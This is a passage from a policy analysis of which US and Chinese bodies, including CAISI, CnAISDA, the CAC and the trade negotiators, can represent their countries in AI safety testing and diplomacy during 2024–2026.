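However, later in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Asia Society considers this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The leaders could reach this agreement without capable agencies because neither side had to test a model or report a result. The claim about channels and processes therefore seems most convincing for agreements whose terms somebody has to measure.

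### A mandate to represent American interests

One of the duties NIST lists for the American institute, now called CAISI, is to "represent U.S. interests internationally". This duty is narrower than speaking for the country. CAISI is to resist foreign rules that burden American technology and, with other NIST staff, to secure American dominance of international standards. Neither task includes negotiating on behalf of the government.

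Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had a different role abroad. When the Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, the department wanted it to work with similar bodies in allied countries and align their efforts. The present wording, which the department introduced in June 2025, shifts the emphasis from coordinating with foreign testers to defending national interests against foreign governments. In practice the institute still does both, as its work in the Network shows, but a foreign official now has more reason to wonder which it is doing.

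The same list makes CAISI the "primary point of contact" in government for the AI industry, but it names no such contact for foreign governments. It also has CAISI lead only unclassified evaluations of national security risks, which left room for another agency to take charge of classified ones.

Funding also limits the US institute. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the institute to grow, counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the institute would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Of this, $10.2 million, slightly more than the whole congressional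 allocation, would go to distributing findings, shaping international standards and dealing with industry, excluding computing and support costs.

IFP also estimates that a cheaper version, in which the institute holds two meetings a year and sends a small team to international standards bodies, would cost $26 million a year. The president's budget request for 2027 is close to this, at $27 million. IFP is an advocate, and its estimates apply one high salary to all staff, so the true cost may be lower. But even if it were half as much, the institute could not do much to represent the country on its present budget.

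### Eight American bodies

The table compares eight bodies against the four requirements. It draws largely on the Asia Society's map of American agencies and adds later changes from 2026.

| Body | Technical knowledge | Legal power to commit the US | Political access | Control over follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The most experience in government of testing frontier models | Only with full powers | Weak on paper; reportedly now has an informal line to the White House | None; relies on voluntary agreements |
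| Commerce Department | Through NIST and CAISSI | Only with full powers | Cabinet secretary | Export controls |
| National Cyber Director | Cyber defence policy | Only with full powers | Office inside the White House | Coordinates agencies and makes requests of companies |
| NSA | Classified cyber expertise | Only with full powers | Through defence and intelligence chiefs | Decides which models are "covered"; cannot block a release |
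| National Nuclear Security Administration (Energy Department) | Classified nuclear and radiological tests | Only with full powers | Through the energy secretary | Nuclear sites and secrets, but not AI releases |
| White House science office | Science and AI policy | Only with full powers | Its director advises the president | Helps to write plans that other agencies carry out |
| State Department | Diplomacy and arms control | Yes; the secretary has it by office | Cabinet secretary | Very little |
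| Treasury | Finance; few AI staff | Only with full powers | Strong; its secretary leads the talks with China | Helps to run the new testing process |

No body in the table is strong in every column. Only the State Department has the legal power to speak for the country by virtue of its office, and its arms-control bureau is well suited to talks about escalation or military risks. But it has almost no leverage over AI developers, and the Asia Society doubts that an arms-control approach would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial products.

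Commerce probably comes closest to covering everything. It contains the institute, its secretary sits in the cabinet, and it can restrict exports of a model, as it did with an Anthropic model in June. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let the institute evaluate their models. Commerce would be the obvious lead if only expertise and regulatory tools mattered.

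The nuclear agency is easy to overlook, but since April 2024 it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to find out whether the models could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. The Asia Society describes this as the only classified testing of frontier models that the government had regularly done. It also suggests that such weapons could be a good early subject for talks with China, since neither country wants other states or groups to acquire them. CAISI's chemists and biologists would be the wrong people to lead that discussion, and the nuclear agency would not be much help on autonomous AI agents.

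In mid-2026, the Asia Society thought that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was trying to lead on frontier models but that his office had less influence than the Treasury or the NSA. It now seems to have underestimated his office, which reportedly made the September request about British testers. The office has no obvious power to give developers orders, but its position in the White House appears to have given the request enough weight.

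### How the institute's standing changed in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as the institute's director in April after four days. According to the Asia Society, the White House pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Defense Department and with David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI. Burns had the expertise the institute needs, and he had gained it at the kind of company where most such experts work. If working at such a company disqualifies people, it will be hard to close the gap between expertise and authority through recruitment.

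Commerce then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July, leaving the institute without a permanent leader while the US government was still rethinking how to oversee frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A foreign counterpart would have dealt with three heads of the institute in about three months, counting the acting one.

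The executive order of 2 June had a more lasting effect. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead on frontier models. They had 60 days to set up the classified cyber tests and the voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government early access to a model, ask whether the model counts as "covered", and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it next. The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

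Commerce has a modest role. Under the order, the three lead departments must consult it when they design the tests and the framework. When the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, he must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, but he need not consult Commerce. The Asia Society says the process runs "in coordination with CAISI", which the order allows but does not require.

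BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft that the White House had rejected in May. The draft left the commerce secretary out of the list of officials to be consulted. It also gave the government up to 90 days with a model, compared with 30 in the signed order and the 14 that some in the industry had wanted. The signed order includes Commerce, though not in a leading role, so someone evidently argued for adding it.

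The order left the institute's listed tasks in place, and CAISSI still leads unclassified tests, including on biology and chemical weapons. But the order gave others the formal decision about a model's cyber abilities, which were the government's most urgent concern in 2026.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and describes a fight in the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public may see. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. He argued in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American firms avoid unsafe Chinese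 models.

Senator Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Howard Lutnick, the secretary whose department houses the institute, only got a copy. Budd presumably wrote to the people he thought could change the decision.

Despite the pause, NIST later posted its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the institute published its joint work with Britain on Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have objected mainly to publishing results on American models, but they have not given this reason in any public document. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

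The voluntary framework is just as hard to examine, because the government has not published it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished it by the deadline of 1 August and arranged to brief companies. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way, in which case CAISSI may have a larger part in it than the order suggests. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. A foreign government therefore has no public text showing which American office tests what, and in which order.

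On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as joint heads, and also lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries as members. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

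Meanwhile, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Both could happen, because an institute that reports to the White House would have better political access and might have more influence abroad, but foreign testers would have more reason to question its results. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House gave no specific answers and referred instead to the new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his outside science advisers.

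### Is divided responsibility really the problem?

Few governments rely on one agency with a single spokesman for any complicated subject, and the United States may not need to for AI. Trade, climate and arms control all involve several ministries, so governments send mixed delegations. In the 2015 nuclear talks with Iran, the United States needed both its secretary of state, John Kerry, to lead the politics and its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, to work out technical terms with the head of Iran's atomic agency.

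A mixed delegation on AI could draw on experts who already know each other, even if their superiors disagree. Since November 2024, the institute has chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings agencies together to test models for national security risks. The founding members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

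A delegation also lets an institute contribute without leading. The Asia Society considers CAISSI indispensable to serious talks about evaluation but awkward as China's formal counterpart, because it publishes critical assessments of Chinese models. Its staff would be less exposed as advisers to a diplomat or a Treasury official. Merging everything into one agency would make this arrangement harder, since the same people would test Chinese models, defend American companies and negotiate with Beijing.

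The more fundamental objection is that organisation matters less than trust. If Washington believes that Beijing would use talks to learn about American models, or Beijing believes that American safety rules are meant to hold China back, a better organised delegation will not help much. The Iranian case supports this view. A well-designed delegation produced a detailed agreement, but the United States left it in 2018 after a change of president.

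The Asia Society largely accepts the point, calling mistrust and strategic competition "fundamental". It claims only that poor organisation explains why cooperation may fail even when leaders want it. The dispute over British access supports this narrower claim better than anything from US-China relations, because mistrust between the British and American governments was not the obvious obstacle. An office outside the relationship between the two institutes still interrupted their work. A unified American agency might have made the same decision, but British officials would at least have known whom to ask.

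A mixed delegation needs members who stay in their jobs long enough to learn the subject and get to know the other side. It also needs someone to settle disputes among them, for instance when the NSA wants to keep a threshold secret that the diplomats would like to discuss. The United States did not meet these needs very well in 2026. The Super Intelligence Force is senior enough to settle such disputes, but its announced job is to coordinate work within the federal government, and Trump has not publicly given it authority to negotiate with other countries.

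## Who speaks for China?

China also divides responsibility for AI among many offices, and until 2025 it had no counterpart to the American or British AI safety institutes. It now has the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks whose leaders present it abroad as China's version of an institute. The association includes many of the Chinese experts whom a foreign tester would want to meet, but ministries and the Communist Party hold the power to regulate developers and sign agreements.

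### How the question arose

In 2024 several prominent Chinese scientists wanted their country to have an institute. One was Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At a conference that July, he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for an institute that could join the growing network, according to Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

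The US government was then preparing to host the Network's first meeting, in November. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, that China did not want to be left out. People working on international AI policy told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Sheehan doesn't name these people, so the condition may have been an official American position or only well-informed advice. If it was official, the organisers applied it selectively, because they invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institute either.

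Chinese officials debated the matter through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body. Some of the rivalry was visible from outside. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local institute, and the Beijing institute, which shortens its name to "Beijing-AISI", hosted a meeting with UK AISI that October. Several websites also claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

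Elmgren and Guest suggested two further reasons for the delay. A country that wants to lead on AI governance might not want to copy a British and American model, and it would be embarrassing to copy the model and still not be invited. The meeting went ahead without a Chinese member, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

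### The candidates in 2024

Because China had no official institute, foreign governments had to work out for themselves whom to approach. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an IAPS study published in October 2024, was meant to help them. Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for institutions that had links to the Chinese government and did work similar to that of the British and American institutes. They then judged each candidate on the usual functions of a safety institute, which are research, standards and cooperation, and found five that seemed most promising.

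| Candidate | What it is | Recommended subject | Relevant work by 2024 | Place in CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank in the industry ministry | Evaluations | Fangsheng, a platform for testing models | Founding member |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Research, evaluations and cooperation | OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform | Founding member |
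| TC260 | National committee on cybersecurity standards | Standards | A voluntary risk framework and a standard for testing generative AI | None |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Cooperation | International conferences and unofficial talks | Through Tsinghua |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed laboratory | Cooperation | Safety forums and dialogues with Western scientists | Founding member |

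No candidate covered all three functions well. "Safety" also meant something broader in China than at UK AISI. CAICT's platform tested for "public order and morality" as well as gender bias and violent content. TC260's testing standard covered political control of content alongside bias and privacy. An early draft of the standard mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of a more authoritative national version left them out.

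Elmgren and Guest recommended different bodies for different subjects, which was probably the best advice available at the time. But a foreign institute that followed it would have had up to five Chinese counterparts, and none of them could have told it which of the others the government preferred.

### What CnAISDA is

The government appears to have chosen CnAISDA, which held its launch in Paris in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit. Its eight founding members are CAICT, BAAI, the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another research body under the industry ministry. Neither of the two city institutes is a member, but Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing one, is among the experts listed on CnAISDA's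 website.

The association is centred at Tsinghua University, where it has its address and phone number. When DigiChina looked at the association's website just before the launch, the site was only in English, had many dead links, and named ten experts but no director. It described the association as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad.

The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the government has long insisted on balancing it with development. The English order probably suits foreign audiences, while the Chinese order suits a government that mainly wants AI for economic growth.

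It is harder to establish who is in charge of CnAISDA. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's main public advocate, wrote that it was "established with government support", without naming an office. Later evidence points to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. The head of an NDRC research centre spoke at a CnAISDA event in July 2025, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs the association. Sheehan writes that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government but that he and others "were told that it is under the NDRC".

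These reports are consistent, and the link between the NDRC and CnAISDA is probably real, but none of them explains what it involves. The NDRC might approve CnAISDA's agenda, or it might do little more than send someone to its conferences. Two of the founding members also belong to a different ministry, so an instruction from the NDRC to the association would not necessarily bind them.

### What the Carnegie study established

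The most thorough account of the association's origins is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. It is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

The firmest finding is that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test models itself. Unlike UK AISI, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Some of its members did test models, though the quality of their work was sometimes unclear.

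At the launch, the association presented a document with six proposals. The association wanted the United Nations to be the central platform for AI governance, with institutes around the world discussing common risks and sharing good practice. It also called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and for the ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. These proposals are more ambitious than the Network's principles on measurement, but they did not come with a Chinese agency to carry them out, and a university or think tank cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

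In the study, Singer and colleagues are more tentative about motives. They think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions, while the scientists involved were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. This fits the timing and the scientists' earlier statements, but outsiders can't easily check what Chinese leaders wanted. Singer and colleagues were also puzzled by the role of CCID, which had done little on AI safety, and suggested that it might provide administrative support or represent industrial development interests within the group.

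They also saw signs that the association might be influencing the leadership. In April 2025 a Politburo study session on AI called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. CnAISDA's experts plausibly helped bring this about, but people such as Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), had access to officials long before the association existed.

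### What it has done since

The Carnegie researchers suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China. The association hosted a plenary session there, the first at the conference to focus on AI safety, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. The speakers included Yao and three other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson.

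CAICT and other members of CnAISDA used the session to release a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. The set expanded on one that 17 companies had signed in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT, adding passages on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second. CnAISDA provided the platform for the release, but CAICT's president led it, and Secrss reports that CAICT would work with the companies to put the commitments into practice, including through disclosure and testing.

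As of October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website for the organisation. Its members still do the testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register for CAICT's own 2026 safety assessments.

The association was active again at the 2026 conference, where on 18 July it organised a closed meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) records talks by Yao on automated evaluation and by a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher on judging how mature a developer's safety practices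 are. The participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have. After almost a year and a half, CnAISDA was still convening such discussions and had published no record of a joint test with a foreign institute.

### The case for and against a coalition

A coalition let the Chinese government recognise most of the competing institutions without choosing one over the others. It was also quick to set up, because the experts kept their existing jobs. Canada and France had already spread their institutes' work across existing organisations. Backing a coalition left Chinese ministries free to decide later how strictly to regulate frontier models.

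CnAISDA gives foreign governments a Chinese body to contact. Elmgren and Guest had pointed out that without an institute, foreigners had to guess which Chinese bodies were influential. They added that a single institute could have managed domestic interests and had a routine way of bringing in senior party officials. CnAISDA makes the guessing easier, but it is doubtful that it can do the other two things, which require staff and a mandate that other agencies respect.

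An analyst who attended the Paris summit was harsher, writing in the newsletter Geopolitechs soon afterwards that CnAISDA was a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, "not even a concrete organization". To the analyst, this design suggested that Chinese institutions had no common leadership on AI safety and that the government had not yet decided what it wanted. That reading was reasonable in early 2025, but it is less convincing now because the government has had more than a year to replace the association with an agency and does not seem to have tried.

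Paul Triolo, who visited the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single institute. In his part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter and which standards to use. China has governed semiconductors and quantum technology in a similar way, through overlapping institutions. Triolo's account explains well how the technical work gets done, but not whose word a foreign government should rely on.

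Neither CnAISDA nor UK AISI can commit its country, but UK AISI can promise the help of its own testers, and CnAISDA has none. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT would have to agree separately to any testing, so a foreign institute might as well ask them directly. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses in a model. The Shanghai laboratory has also used UK AISI's Inspect software for its own study of frontier risks.

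Two of the coalition's members also create difficulties for it. The Shanghai laboratory develops its own models, so other Chinese companies might not want it to examine theirs, and Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand access before release. BAAI has been on the US Entity List since March 2025, which restricts American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid talking to BAAI, but an American official may prefer to avoid a coalition that includes it.

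China is still outside the Network, even though the association is the kind of body that China was reportedly told to create. No public record shows that China has applied to join, and it may not want to. Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the Network as a Western effort to set testing standards without China. The Asia Society wrote in mid-2026 that US officials, including those from the American institute, had not engaged seriously with China's safety experts.

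### The bodies with authority

A government that wants a commitment from China has to approach agencies other than CnAISDA. Sheehan matches each of the main agencies to the subjects it could best discuss with the United States. The table is based on his matches, and some of the limits it lists come from the Asia Society.

| Body | Power over AI | Subject it could speak to | Limits as a counterpart |
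|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; runs mandatory testing | Testing and standards for frontier models | Mostly domestic; long focused on political content |
| NDRC | Plans the economy; reportedly coordinates AI policy | AI policy as a whole | Not a technical agency; its coordinating role is unofficial |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds major projects; advises the leadership | The direction of the science and its long-term effects | Only an indirect role in regulation |
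| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy; supports the CAC's rules | Practical uses and industry standards | Not the lead regulator |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | International and multilateral governance | Cannot direct the other agencies; little technical capacity |

Unlike most institutes in the Network, the CAC can require developers to register and test their models before release. It also has close access to China's top leadership, because it serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff. But most of its tests were designed to keep politically unwelcome material off the internet, and Sheehan believes it has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials.

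People who follow the CAC disagree about how far its interests have widened. Sheehan thinks its interests have changed over the past two years. In September 2025, TC260 and a national cybersecurity centre, which both work under the CAC, published a second AI Safety Governance Framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. TC260 has since created a working group on AI safety to turn such concerns into technical standards. But people close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin, one of Triolo's co-authors, in Shanghai in 2026 that safety in practice still meant security and control of information. Both accounts may be right, because the framework is not binding and a regulator can publish a broad list of risks long before it makes companies test for them.

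Sheehan's description of the NDRC relies more on inference. He believes Chinese leaders asked the agency to coordinate AI policy across the government after the release of ChatGPT, but they never announced this. He has heard, but can't confirm, that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group of several agencies. The public evidence is indirect. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been the second agency listed on important AI regulations, and it leads the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

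The science ministry was more prominent in the early international meetings. One of its vice ministers, Wu Zhaohui, led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley Park in 2023, while a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, led the delegation in Paris in 2025. Sheehan suggests two reasons for the change. The Paris summit put more emphasis on AI's benefits, and China was invited to it earlier, whereas Chinese leaders thought the British had invited them at the last minute. If so, the choice of representative depended partly on the host.

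The foreign ministry has the clearest formal authority. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy within the ministry, and the department's head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs". The ministry relies heavily on outsiders for expertise, including the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads and where Fu is honorary dean. The same small group advises China's diplomats and runs much of CnAISDA, and this overlap may give the association more influence than its lack of staff suggests.

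Sheehan acknowledges that his map has limits. Outsiders find it hard to understand rivalries inside the Chinese system, and he has never been a diplomat or arranged official talks. China will also choose its own representatives, whatever Washington prefers. The formal organization chart can mislead because party bodies hold more power than the ministries beneath them. He thinks the officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while powerful officials often have little experience or interest in talking to foreigners.

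Events in July 2026 support parts of the map. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on behalf of the Chinese government. A day later, the NDRC and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI that covers data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The plan fits the broad economic role that Sheehan assigns to the NDRC, and is evidence that the agency now works on foreign as well as domestic AI policy.

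### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced CnAISDA?

In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Under this prediction, the CAC would concentrate on domestic regulation and the organisation would represent China and its allies abroad. The author knows the subject well and is a former government lawyer who now works for a global technology company, according to Geopolitechs' *About Geotechnopolitics*. But the article cites no official source for the prediction, and the organisation was then only a proposal.

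The latest evidence is mostly against the idea that officials have given CnAISDA's role to another body. CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai two days after the signing ceremony, and Tsinghua's report on the meeting, dated 22 July, says that CnAISDA is "representing China" and will strengthen its exchanges with institutes around the world. Tsinghua is a founding member of CnAISDA, so its description doesn't prove that the government agrees. Still, a university so close to the state would probably not have repeated the claim that week if officials had just given the role to somebody else.

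The two bodies also do different things. Graylin and colleagues describe the organisation's purpose as building infrastructure and skills in developing countries, whereas CnAISDA's meetings are about evaluations and standards. The organisation had 29 founding members and soon gained eight more, so it cannot act as the counterpart of one country's testers. China takes part through its government, as the other members do.

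The prediction was more accurate about political attention. Xi opened the 2026 conference and presented the organisation as a milestone in the history of AI, while CnAISDA held a closed meeting the next evening. Governments that want China's support on training, computing power or access to AI now have a more important body to approach than CnAISDA.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August 2026. It could therefore still take up testing, and China would then have to send people who know how to evaluate a model. Many of the obvious candidates already work for CnAISDA's members.

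## Who takes part when the United States and China talk directly?

Diplomats and security officials led the first US-China government talks on AI, in 2024. Trade negotiators took over when the two countries tried again in 2026. Neither government has publicly given the American institute, China's CnAISDA or any other evaluator a role in the new talks, although the American side wants to discuss how to test models.

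### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the first talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A US official quoted in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) expected the two sides to exchange views on technical risks but not to issue a joint statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda also included global governance and "other issues", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

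| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Also took part | Senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies | Science ministry, NDRC, CAC and industry ministry |
| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI sector, including chip exports |

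Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China put its America desk in charge of its delegation, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI. It infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, was there only in support, and the article does not mention the American institute.

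Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it never took place. The Trump administration was lukewarm at first and more interested in chip controls, but the change of president can't be the whole explanation, because Biden still had several months in office after the agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the make-up of the delegations, much as the Asia Society does, and want senior officials to bring real technical experts next time.

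The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks for the two presidents' statement that November on human control over nuclear weapons (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The talks may have helped, but the presidents themselves made the statement, at their last meeting.

### How the trade negotiators took over

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as CGTN (2026) reported. The White House had published its list of results on 17 May, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but it had still not formally announced a dialogue, according to Geopolitechs. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that these were "a little hard" to agree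 on while the countries were competing.

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was much keener. He called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, and said they aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that, by July, officials were planning to meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

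They met on the weekend before the visit, as part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. This time China's commerce ministry described the talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called them the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism and said that follow-up work would continue there. The Geneva talks had also been called a "first" dialogue, so China seems to be treating this as a new channel and not as the missing second round of those talks.

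Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng became the main figures in the direct talks. They had led their countries' trade talks since 2025, so they already had a working relationship and a reason to meet when the presidents wanted to discuss AI. Neither government has explained the choice, but it is fairly safe to infer that it was made for convenience. Both men also have some connection to AI policy. Bessent's department helps run the American testing process, and He Lifeng headed the NDRC until 2023. However, the texts the governments published in September don't name anyone to lead the new dialogue.

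### What a trade channel gains and costs

The main gain from using the trade channel is access to the two presidents. Bessent travelled with Trump to the Shenzhen meeting in November and explained its results on television the next day. A vice premier outranks the ministers whose departments would have to carry out an agreement, whereas the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese side in Geneva could not give those departments orders. The trade channel has also been more active, meeting eight times by September, while the Geneva channel met once.

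The main drawback is that trade negotiators work apart from the people who test models. They can agree that each side should examine its models before release, but they would need help to decide whether a Chinese test and an American one measure the same thing. Experts may have joined the September talks or advised from outside, but neither government appears to have published a list of who attended the discussion of AI.

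CAISI's testers may also find it awkward that their own department, Commerce, disagrees with the Treasury about China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent have differed over restrictions on AI chips. Bessent played down the disagreement in November, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Commerce tightened the restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

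The connection to trade makes it harder to protect the AI talks from other disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to shared technical risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This is difficult when the negotiators mainly deal with tariffs and technology. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapsed, the AI talks could easily collapse too, although the negotiators might also value a subject on which they could still agree.

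Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But that, too, depends on having people present who can tell whether an answer is informative.

Some Chinese scholars want evaluators more directly involved. aisafetychina quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluations and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging evaluation methods, but warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. If she is right, Bessent could not simply hand over American test standards, and specialists from both countries would have to work out standards that neither side regarded as the other's.

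### What the two governments agreed

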